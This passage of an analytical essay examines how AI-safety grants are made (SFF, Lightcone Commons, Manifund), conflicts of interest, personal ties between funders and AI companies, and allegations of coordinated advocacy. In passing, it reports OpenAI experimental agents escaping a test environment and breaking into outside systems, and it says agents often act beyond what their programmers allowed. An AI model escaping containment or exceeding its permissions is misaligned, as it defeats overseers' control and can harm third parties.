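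Those evaluators had little time for each application. SFC told them to expect about 30 hours of work, and the round had around 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before. That averages nine minutes per proposal. A Main Track evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the required tasks took far longer than 30 hours, that the software sometimes deleted notes, and that some colleagues did not understand the functions they were drawing. One set of curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The evaluator thought they had read no application in full.

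SFC replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the detailed work. It also found the lost text in its edit logs. A second evaluator agreed with the criticism, but thought the $1.7 million limit might have been their own and made more sense in context. The original critic still judged the final grants moderately good, probably achieving over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

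The critic also said that confusing new policies would exclude much advocacy work. In September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He added that SFC had not facilitated some grants that evaluators had recommended.

SFC can object to a grant and decline to process it. This provides a check on a method that otherwise lets one enthusiast get an applicant funded, but it also lets a company overrule the evaluators. To help it decide, SFC asked a panel of outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that these opinions are not binding. SFC had earlier told Speculators and evaluators by mistake that the panel could approve or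 veto grants, and Ashkie took responsibility for the error.

SFC formed the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Four of the nine have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. At least three of the four are also grantees. In 2025 SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $772,000 for its separate Action Fund and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation.

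Organisations in the same field may know about dangers that SFC would miss, but they may also compete with the applicant for money or staff. SFC usually tells Speculators and evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders see who gave each opinion. This lets organisations be candid, but it also means an applicant cannot find out whether a rival advised against it.

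### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop SFF's software before starting his own platform. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) offered donors a version of the S-process with shorter applications and no limit on the number of funders.

Applicants describe their work, their plans for the money, the people involved and some logistical details. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied. Each evaluator ranks projects by the value of further funding, and each funder can rank evaluators, projects or both. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a funder with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000, with the larger funder paying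 about $67,000 and the smaller about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make, though Lightcone can refuse to process the payment. Funders can also appoint "direct grantors", who make immediate grants on their own authority. If the next round allocates money to the same project, that money first repays the grantor's budget.

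Manifund listed 15 evaluators for the first round, including several of the best-known writers on AI risk. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo, Scott Alexander, and Habryka himself. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. On the expected $45 million, fees would total $900,000 before discounts, an average of $60,000 per evaluator. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors, which is a different skill from choosing good grants.

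By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and posted a report on what it funded. According to its *Apply for funding*, funders may also choose to publish their grants, and evaluators their rankings. All funders, evaluators and direct grantors on the platform can normally see an application and may show it to outsiders for advice.

### Regranting at Manifund

On Manifund, an applicant posts a public proposal, and a regrantor can fund it without a committee's approval. Other donors can contribute too. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, leads the platform's Falcon Fund. The fund had $500,000 for grants, mainly between $25,000 and $150,000, and aimed to decide within a week.

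Personal acquaintance has the most direct influence under this method, since a regrantor can fund someone simply because they know and trust them. Manifund's main safeguard is that anyone can read the proposal, see who funded it and comment. Habryka, for example, argued in a public comment that the strongest reason for most people on Manifund not to fund the research group Epoch was that large funders would probably support it. He also posted an update there about Lightcone's fundraising. Both comments appeared under his name, so readers could take his position into account, which they could not do with private advice.

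### Recusal and disclosure

At the start of a round, SFF's evaluators check the list of applicants and declare any conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each one. An evaluator with a conflict cannot direct money to the applicant and stays out of the discussion about it, except to answer questions.

Recusal has less effect here than on a committee that votes, because an applicant needs only one other enthusiastic evaluator. Soares, MIRI's president, sat on the Main Track in 2025, when almost all of MIRI's SFF funding came from the Freedom Track. This is consistent with the rule working and other evaluators independently liking MIRI, but also with colleagues doing each other favours. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the published figures, since SFF gives amounts by track, not by evaluator, and one of the three Freedom Track evaluators that year was anonymous.

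Lightcone Commons had a conflict of interest over fees in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million, and its head, Caleb Parikh, was one of the evaluators who could earn a percentage fee. Lightcone waived its own 3% fee and the evaluators' 2% fee on that money. The waiver removed the financial incentive but did not address the more important possibility that evaluators would favour friends and former colleagues.

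Coefficient Giving's best-known disclosure is still its 2017 statement about the OpenAI grant, which listed an engagement and a shared house. Its newer policy of giving away shares in the AI companies it invests in covers financial interests but not friendships. Disclosure is most useful when it names both the relationship and the person who made the decision. Manifund comes closest to this because its regrantors make their decisions individually and in public.

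### The case for relying on people one knows

Open competitions are expensive. Manifund's grantmaking.ai programme received 581 applications for 33 grants averaging $30,303. At that size, a full investigation could easily cost more than the grant. A grantmaker who already knows the applicant can decide in an afternoon, and speed matters when a project has to hire someone or pay for computing time. SFF's Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, months before SFF announced anything from its main round.

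Acquaintances also know things that applications leave out. Applicants have a reason to oversell themselves, as Habryka points out, and a former colleague may know whether someone finishes what they start. Still, a funder can learn these things without relying on friends. *SFF is very suboptimal* complains that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year and that its evaluators lack information that professional grantmakers have. Permanent staff could follow applicants over time and gather that information.

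Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to bring a lot of new money into philanthropy after the companies go public. He fears that they will choose safe, easily explained projects or give their money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave a related reason for closing it in 2026, saying that institutional friction had made it hard to support individuals, companies and work close to policy.

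### The case against

The same people often evaluate grants for several funders. Alexander evaluated grants for SFF in 2024 and 2026, Soares did so in 2025, and Mowshowitz has done so four times. All three joined Lightcone's first round. Several managers of the Long-Term Future Fund planned to continue choosing grants there too, or at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also put money into Lightcone's round. An applicant who tries several funders may therefore meet some of the same evaluators, so counting grantmakers overstates how many independent opinions are available.

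A close circle can also mistake its own favourites for unusual ideas. Work on the mathematics of goal-directed systems may look eccentric to most philanthropists, but it has had supporters around MIRI for two decades, while a critic of that tradition may find none. A funder can change this by choosing different evaluators, as SFF did with its Fairness Track. In 2025 that track supplied a $170,000 grant to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, which neither of the other tracks backed. But the funders still decide how much to trust those evaluators, and the Fairness Track directed about 5% of the money that year.

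Familiarity matters even more when evaluators are short of time. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that he had spent well beyond the required hours on SFF's applications and still could not seriously investigate all the promising ones. He called "substantial reliance on heuristics" inevitable. In 2026 he had already evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds. Such an evaluator can judge returning applicants from memory but must spend scarce hours on new ones, which puts new applicants at a disadvantage even if the evaluator is fair.

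Relying on personal judgment is easiest to justify for small first grants, such as those regrantors used to help start Timaeus. Those grants put little money at risk, and later funders could look at what the group had done. Personal judgment is much harder to justify for large grants and renewals, because the funder has time to ask for opinions from outside the circle, and asking costs little compared with the grant.

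Mowshowitz also worries that once evaluators can direct money, their friends have a reason to tell them what they want to hear. He says this has not happened to him through SFF, but that he will watch for it at Lightcone Commons.

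## Personal ties between donors, grantees and AI companies

Many of the people who fund AI-safety work, do that work or build the AI systems it concerns have worked together, shared houses or married each other, and some grantmakers fund people they know. A tie here means any relationship that could give one person influence over another's decisions, but some ties are much better evidence of influence than others.

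| Kind of tie, strongest first | What it can do | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The payer can stop paying | Many grantees have several funders |
| Current employment | The employer sets the work and can end it | Employees sometimes dissent or quit |
| Board seat | A director votes on leadership and strategy | Other directors can outvote one member |
| Marriage or shared household | The two share interests and talk daily | It carries no formal power |
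| Past employment | Former colleagues know and may trust each other | They may also have fallen out |
| Conference attendance | People get a chance to meet | Critics and recruiters attend too |
| Forum account | Almost nothing | Anyone can register |

The order is only a rough guide. For example, a marriage between the head of a foundation and the head of a company is more informative than a $500 grant. Dates also matter, because a tie can influence a decision only if one of the two people was in a position to make that decision while the tie lasted.

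### Karnofsky and the Amodeis

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. Her brother Dario is the company's chief executive.

| Period | Karnofsky's position | What he could affect | The Amodeis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Leader of Open Philanthropy; OpenAI director | AI-safety grants; OpenAI's safety and governance | Worked at OpenAI, then left to start Anthropic |
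| 2021–2024 | Senior role at Open Philanthropy; left OpenAI's board in 2021 | AI-safety grants | Ran Anthropic |
| 2024 | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | Policy debate, but no grants | Ran Anthropic |
| Since January 2025 | Anthropic employee | Anthropic's safety policy | Run Anthropic |

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei were engaged when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. His housemates Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on the grant. Open Philanthropy chose its candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", so it relied partly on OpenAI employees. It did not report that anyone had recused themselves.

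From 2021 to 2024, Karnofsky had a senior role at the largest funder of groups that study and criticise AI companies while his wife was president of one of those companies. A funder in that position can help a company without giving it money, for instance by declining to fund groups that campaign against it. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", though a refusal alone cannot establish that motive.

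Karnofsky thought that, given his marriage, Open Philanthropy would benefit from more clarity about his role in its funding decisions. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he would have no authority over grants in his new role and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest. He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he favoured would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares he was exposed to through his wife.

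Anthropic hired him soon afterwards without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he answered to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models. He led development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026. That version recommends that large AI companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims, and bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic.

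Karnofsky himself pointed out a gap in that protection. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as writing that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. A reviewer might own no Anthropic shares and still hope for gifts from people who do. He also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. That position is consistent with wanting a worldwide pause, but it is also convenient for an employee of an AI company.

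The marriage has become a political issue. In September 2026 a memo by an outside adviser to President Trump circulated in the White House. It called the family's connections "The Anthropic knot" and named both Amodeis among the people who built the effective-altruist network. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) contrasts this with Daniela Amodei's earlier remark about effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology". The couple's jobs, which nobody disputes, matter more than whether she identifies with the term.

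### From funder to evaluator

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation while his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, has since left the funder and in August 2026 co-wrote a report by METR and Redwood Research on an OpenAI security incident. The couple could therefore affect government testing of AI models, advice on grants and, later, independent investigations of AI companies. These moves don't show that either misused a position, but an official who deals with METR ought to disclose that a spouse works on its reports.

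People also move from companies to evaluators. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. If METR reviews Anthropic, Benton will know its systems better than an outsider could, and he will know the people under review.

Conference attendance is weaker evidence. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Anthropic appears to recruit effective altruists, but its employees' attendance may not affect the company's decisions.

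### How the field recruits, debates and certifies

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The activities that spread the community's ideas also bring in members. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company and spend evenings reading papers by other forum members.

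*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' study to warn about monoculture, in which one outlook crowds out the rest, and notes how heavily the AI safety community relies on trust and reputation. Their study is now partly out of date because it describes the field soon after Sam Bankman-Fried's money had enlarged it. It also examines one community in depth rather than comparing it with others, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, such as particle physics.

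Later reporting gives examples of personal acquaintance counting as a qualification. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Even researchers with jobs in the field must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

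Academics also marry each other and hire their former students. The safety field often lacks academia's compulsory review by strangers, though that review is slow and, in computer science, frequently poor. New people are also entering the field, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate across the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which covers matters such as bias and accountability, from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking those who had written a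 paper together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

The researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors to see how much of the separation could arise by chance. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a real but moderate gap. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, compared with 52.9% after shuffling. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics, which weakens the evidence that a few brokers hold the fields together.

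Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where donor-funded groups publish much of their work, and did not measure friendships or funding. Their evidence supports the view that safety and ethics researchers seldom write together, but it cannot show that effective altruists control safety research. Many safety authors may have no connection with the movement.

The critics also have a network. Tech Policy Press noted when it interviewed contributors that Ahmed's paper appeared in the same special issue as one by Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique. If that connection is not enough reason to dismiss Ahmed's findings, personal ties between authors are not enough reason to dismiss a safety paper either.

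### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI, and gave names and dates. Others had made similar charges, including David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who had blamed distrust of the technology on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025).

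The Review argues that effective altruists worked together to use a series of events that began in July, and it supports this mainly by citing personal ties. That month, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. METR and Redwood published their report on the incident on 26 August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

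| Kind of tie | Examples in the Review | Bearing on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | SFF and the Future of Life Institute fund Encode AI, which supported the letter | Shows shared donors, but no instructions |
| Current work | Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, which also supported the letter, advises a forecasting institute that Coefficient Giving mostly funds | The institute has no other part in the story |
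| Marriage or household | Cotra and Christiano; Christiano and Dario Amodei in the 2010s | Gives a channel for contact, but no evidence of a plan |
| Past employment | Cotra at Coefficient Giving; Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt at the careers charity 80,000 Hours | Shows how people entered the field |
| Conference | Hedley spoke at one in 2016 | Ten years before the letter |
| Forum accounts | Five, two of them dating from 2014 | Shows interest in effective altruism |

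Several of the links are accurate. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure confirms the shared house, and Transformer confirms METR's origins. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter from Amuse on X, had already pointed out that SFF's published recommendations for 2025 include $516,000 for Encode.

Other links in the Review are inaccurate or weak. The Review states that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both SFF and the Future of Life Institute. He finances SFF, but Ethan Ashkie heads the company that runs it. Tallinn co-founded the institute with Max Tegmark and others, and Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have led it. The Review also connects Hedley to Bankman-Fried through $17.9 million that the FTX Future Fund gave Longview, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025. The Review lists Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, as a former worker at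 the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes technological progress, so his work there is weak evidence of a tie to a campaign to slow it.

Most surprisingly, the Review mentions no earlier tie between Coxon, the central figure, and the network. A Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, describes several. After university he joined a group of rationalists in London who wanted to remake the British government, and he lived in a house where future Anthropic staff came to parties. Benton, who had just moved to METR, was once his teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

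### The base-rate problem

Whether these ties support the charge depends on how many a reporter would find if nobody had coordinated anything. Suppose a field has 2,000 people and each knows 60 others, chosen at random. The chance that any two of them share an acquaintance is roughly

1 − e^(−60²/2,000) ≈ 83%

If coordinated people always share an acquaintance, finding one multiplies the odds of coordination by only 1/0.83, or about 1.2, which would raise a 20% chance to about 23%. Acquaintances also form clusters, so such links are even more common between people in the same city or speciality. Ten of these links are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly reflect the fact that these people work in the same small field.

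Tracing personal ties can also turn up connections that are not evidence of influence. Peter Thiel, one of MIRI's early backers, co-founded The Stanford Review as a student. This puts the newspaper two steps from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it does not suggest that the newspaper works for him.

A fair test would need a comparison group. The Review could have traced the same ties for safety researchers who did not sign the letter or who ignored Coxon's thread. If those researchers had just as many ties, the ties would not explain who took part.

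### Evidence that people coordinated

The timing of Coxon's announcement is much better evidence. The Review found that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with him about his resignation 18 minutes before he posted his thread from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. The Review is therefore right on the narrow point that Coxon must have arranged the coverage in advance.

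It also noted that three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Amuse on X identified the third as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and reported that a Coefficient Giving employee reposted the thread about 27 minutes after it went up. Advance notice would explain the quick reposts, but the Journal's article was already public, so an advocate who had read it could have looked for the thread.

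Coxon told the Journal that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI-safety community. According to the profile, those people quickly amplified what he wrote. Some coordination around the announcement is therefore very likely.

Coxon may also have had professional help. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays a report by the technology publication Pirate Wires that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, worked on his media appearances. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". His answer is hard to reconcile with the report unless he thought the question was about his decision to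 resign. The firm's client list is weak evidence of a faction, however, because it includes both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, one of the fiercest critics of his movement.

None of this makes Coxon's fear insincere. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accused effective altruists of orchestrating the coverage but accepted that Coxon's alarm "seems heartfelt". Goertzel, a researcher on human-level AI, also portrayed him as a long-standing believer who had entered the industry and chosen when to speak out. The Journal's profile only partly fits this account. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but a friend later failed to persuade him to stop training more powerful models.

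There is far less evidence for the wider charge that the July incident, the letter, the technical report and the resignation were all parts of one plan. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves, and the Review calls it a "standalone" event. Each later step could have been a response to the earlier ones. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people gave much the same warning as Coxon but drew less attention, and attributed the difference to his reach and a more receptive political climate. The network existed then too, which suggests that it could not produce an audience the size of Coxon's at will.

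Evidence for a single plan would have to connect the separate events, such as messages from before 8 September in which the letter's organisers and Coxon agreed on dates, drafts exchanged by Encode and METR, or a grant that paid for the sequence. Even Amuse on X, which attributes much of the episode to Tallinn's money, concedes that no document shows him directing a post. The communications firm's contract would be a good place to start, because its date would show whether the firm helped plan the announcement or was hired after the thread had spread.

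## Whether donors shape what grantees say

A donor can change public debate about AI without planning anything with its grantees. Its influence depends on what a grantee would have said without the grant and how many people would have heard it. Even a large grant makes no difference to debate if the researcher would have posted the same warning on an unpaid blog and reached the same readers, but it makes a big difference if she would otherwise have taken a job in finance and published nothing, even if the donor never mentioned her writing.

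No one can observe what would have happened without the money, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, such as between people who depend on a donor and people who don't, or between a group before and after a donor leaves.

### Four ways money can act

The simplest way donors shape what grantees say is by choosing whom to fund. Jaan Tallinn publishes his priorities for each SFF round. Shapira, who evaluated grants in 2026, explained that Tallinn wants both to restrict AI and to build useful alternatives. His ideas for restricting AI include speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of large models, and a global off switch. A campaigner who has wanted liability laws for years can use SFF money to promote them full-time without changing her views, while someone who thinks such laws are a mistake needs another source of income.

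Donors can greatly distort what the public hears just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers expect a catastrophe. One donor pays 50 of them to write and speak full-time, and other donors pay 10 of the remaining 900 to do the same. Worried researchers then make up 10% of the field but 83% of its paid commentators, although nobody has changed their opinion or said anything insincere.

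Amplification gives a larger audience to people who would have spoken anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI long before most of today's donors arrived. He and Nate Soares now promote their book from MIRI, which donations support, and Mowshowitz credits the book with persuading Congressman Greg Casar to take the risk of extinction seriously. In September 2026 Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and he says at least six came through the room asking questions.

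Money does not explain all of that audience, however. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore said she took PauseAI US volunteers to congressional offices about four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, and that staff were far more receptive than before. Her group, which she says Coefficient Giving refuses to fund, saw the same surge of interest as MIRI, so most of the surge probably came from the news.

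Direction means telling grantees what to say. The Future of Life Institute comes close by giving video makers a list of favoured topics, which sets the subject and some of the slant, though applicants still write the script. A donor who changed a report's conclusion would be directing the grantee much more strongly, and would probably leave evidence in emails or contract terms. The investigations of the network in autumn 2026 found shared donors but no instructions of that kind.

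Silence is the hardest effect to detect because there are no statements to quote. The grantees who ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think of a plan may drop some plans without anyone outside hearing of them. AI companies can silence people too. Most of the speakers in Palisade Research's interviews with AI-company staff about existential risk were former employees. Mowshowitz says current employees are discouraged from talking mainly by cultural pressure but sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Philanthropic money may therefore make people who worry about AI risk more prominent, while company money may make some of them quieter.

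### The case for discounting funded experts

Sceptics of AI-risk advocacy often tell people to follow the money. Their argument has four steps:

1. The main funders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They mostly pay people who share that belief.
3. The belief is therefore more common among people paid to discuss AI risk than among people who understand AI.
4. The public should therefore give less weight to what the paid experts say.

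The first step is true of the largest funders. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has written that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". It is less clearly true of smaller funders outside the network, such as Schmidt Sciences.

The second step is also mostly true. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind automatically rejects submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. But the network's funders have also paid for work that undercuts their own view, which suggests that raising alarm is not their only aim. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave one of its $50,000 first prizes to economists who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. It also supported a forecasting tournament in which generalists with strong forecasting records put the chance of AI causing human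 extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%.

Congressional testimony is some evidence for the third step. In autumn 2026, five witnesses testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. Three came from organisations devoted to AI risk or were known for forecasting it: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo. The other two were experts in law and cybersecurity. Philanthropy helped produce people who could answer the senators' questions, and without it the committee might have relied more on AI companies' staff. But one hearing is a small sample, and it was on a subject that these groups study.

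The fourth step follows only in part. If a donor would have found 50 worried experts to pay whether or not the danger was real, their number is no evidence of danger. This is not a reason to ignore an experiment that a donor paid for, because other people can repeat it and look for mistakes. Funding should therefore matter most when an expert asks to be believed on judgment alone, as with a personal estimate of the chance of extinction.

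### Concern among people the network does not pay

Concern about AI also exists outside the funded groups, which weakens the argument that donors shape what grantees say. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. He had made his career before these donors began funding the field. In autumn 2026 Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google DeepMind team working on faster and cheaper AI chips, saying that he loved his colleagues but that AI was already progressing too fast.

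Coxon is a less clear case. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. AI companies, not philanthropists, had been paying all three. But Coxon had been friends for years with rationalists and people who later joined Anthropic, so he was financially independent of the donors but familiar with their ideas.

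Surveys can reach many more people than a list of resignations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Even so, about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

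Open Philanthropy paid for that survey, and AI Impacts, a research group with close ties to the rationalist community, ran it. The funder paid people who already took extinction risk seriously to write the questions, though it did not choose the respondents' opinions. About 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The answers date from late 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026.

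The Pew Research Center, which does not depend on this network, surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. This fits the optimism in the other survey, but Pew did not ask for a probability of extinction, so its results can't confirm the more alarming figures. The two surveys weaken the claim that donors invented the concern, but they don't support the impression that most AI researchers agree with MIRI.

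Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* expresses an outsider's concern that large parts of the AI world are under the spell of a rationalist subculture, and that many of those raising the alarm know little about the sciences that study intelligence. It still takes the safety problem seriously, because AI agents often do things their programmers neither predicted nor allowed.

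### Whether alarm pays

The argument so far assumes only that donors choose people they agree with. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that grantees also have a financial incentive to raise alarm. In a 2023 article, she put effective altruists' funding of groups concerned with existential risk at half a billion dollars. In her view, these groups have a reason to present each new development as frightening, because their donors might stop giving if the public stopped worrying.

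Critics of AI companies make a similar argument about profits. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. A year later, the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggested that the companies might hope to shape regulation and win over investors before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction also drew attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

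Incentives can influence sincere people. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Dario Amodei were not faking their concern. The same article quotes Shapira's view that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but that the company still gives everyone else an excuse to build AI. Sincerity doesn't rule out influence by a funder or employer, because either can select people who sincerely hold a particular view.

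Mowshowitz answers that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and employees would not have to resign to speak. This is a good reply to the claim that alarm is company policy, but a weaker one to the claim that executives want to control how the alarm is expressed, since a company could gain from a careful essay by its chief executive and lose from an engineer's unplanned thread.

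The pattern of grants fits Weiss-Blatt's argument only loosely, because the largest sums go to research on AI risk rather than to the groups that warn about it most loudly. Coefficient Giving promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. That is over four times the total it has given MIRI, which may be the most alarming of the well-known groups. Elmore's protest group says it cannot get the money at all.

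Research groups do, however, have an interest in the problem remaining serious, because a group that concluded AI was safe would be arguing that its own work was unnecessary. METR, whose work is to look for dangerous abilities and failures of control, has this incentive. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR criticised Anthropic's methods but tentatively agreed with the conclusion. A group that wanted to spread alarm would try to avoid such a finding, though one finding cannot show that the incentive has no effect.

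Critics who point to the funding behind AI-risk warnings have interests too, so if funding is a reason to discount the warnings, it is equally a reason to discount the criticism. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. But he argues that industry insiders and political groups were also spreading attacks on those groups to persuade the public that AI was best left unregulated.

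### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. Later that year, an EA Forum post on funding opportunities listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. It also listed work on whether digital minds could have feelings, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, including LessWrong and its parent, Lightcone.

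The people involved explained the decision differently. Alexander Berger said it reflected Good Ventures' preference rather than his staff's judgment of the grantees, and that Open Philanthropy would look for other donors. Dustin Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that grants used up his attention, energy and reputation as well as his money, and that he wanted his giving to match his own values instead of the community's. Habryka thought concern for reputation had driven the decision, and worried that grantees would learn to avoid unpopular people and ideas.

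Their accounts are compatible. A donor may reasonably refuse to take responsibility for work he does not believe in, and grantees may become more cautious when they see him withdraw. The withdrawal is better evidence of donor power than any statement of priorities, because the grantmakers still thought much of the work was worth funding but could not overrule him.

Evidence that the excluded groups went quiet is harder to find. Lightcone kept LessWrong running and, in 2026, launched Lightcone Commons with Moskovitz among the first funders. Manifund reports that he planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. The Foundation for American Innovation got funding from SFF.

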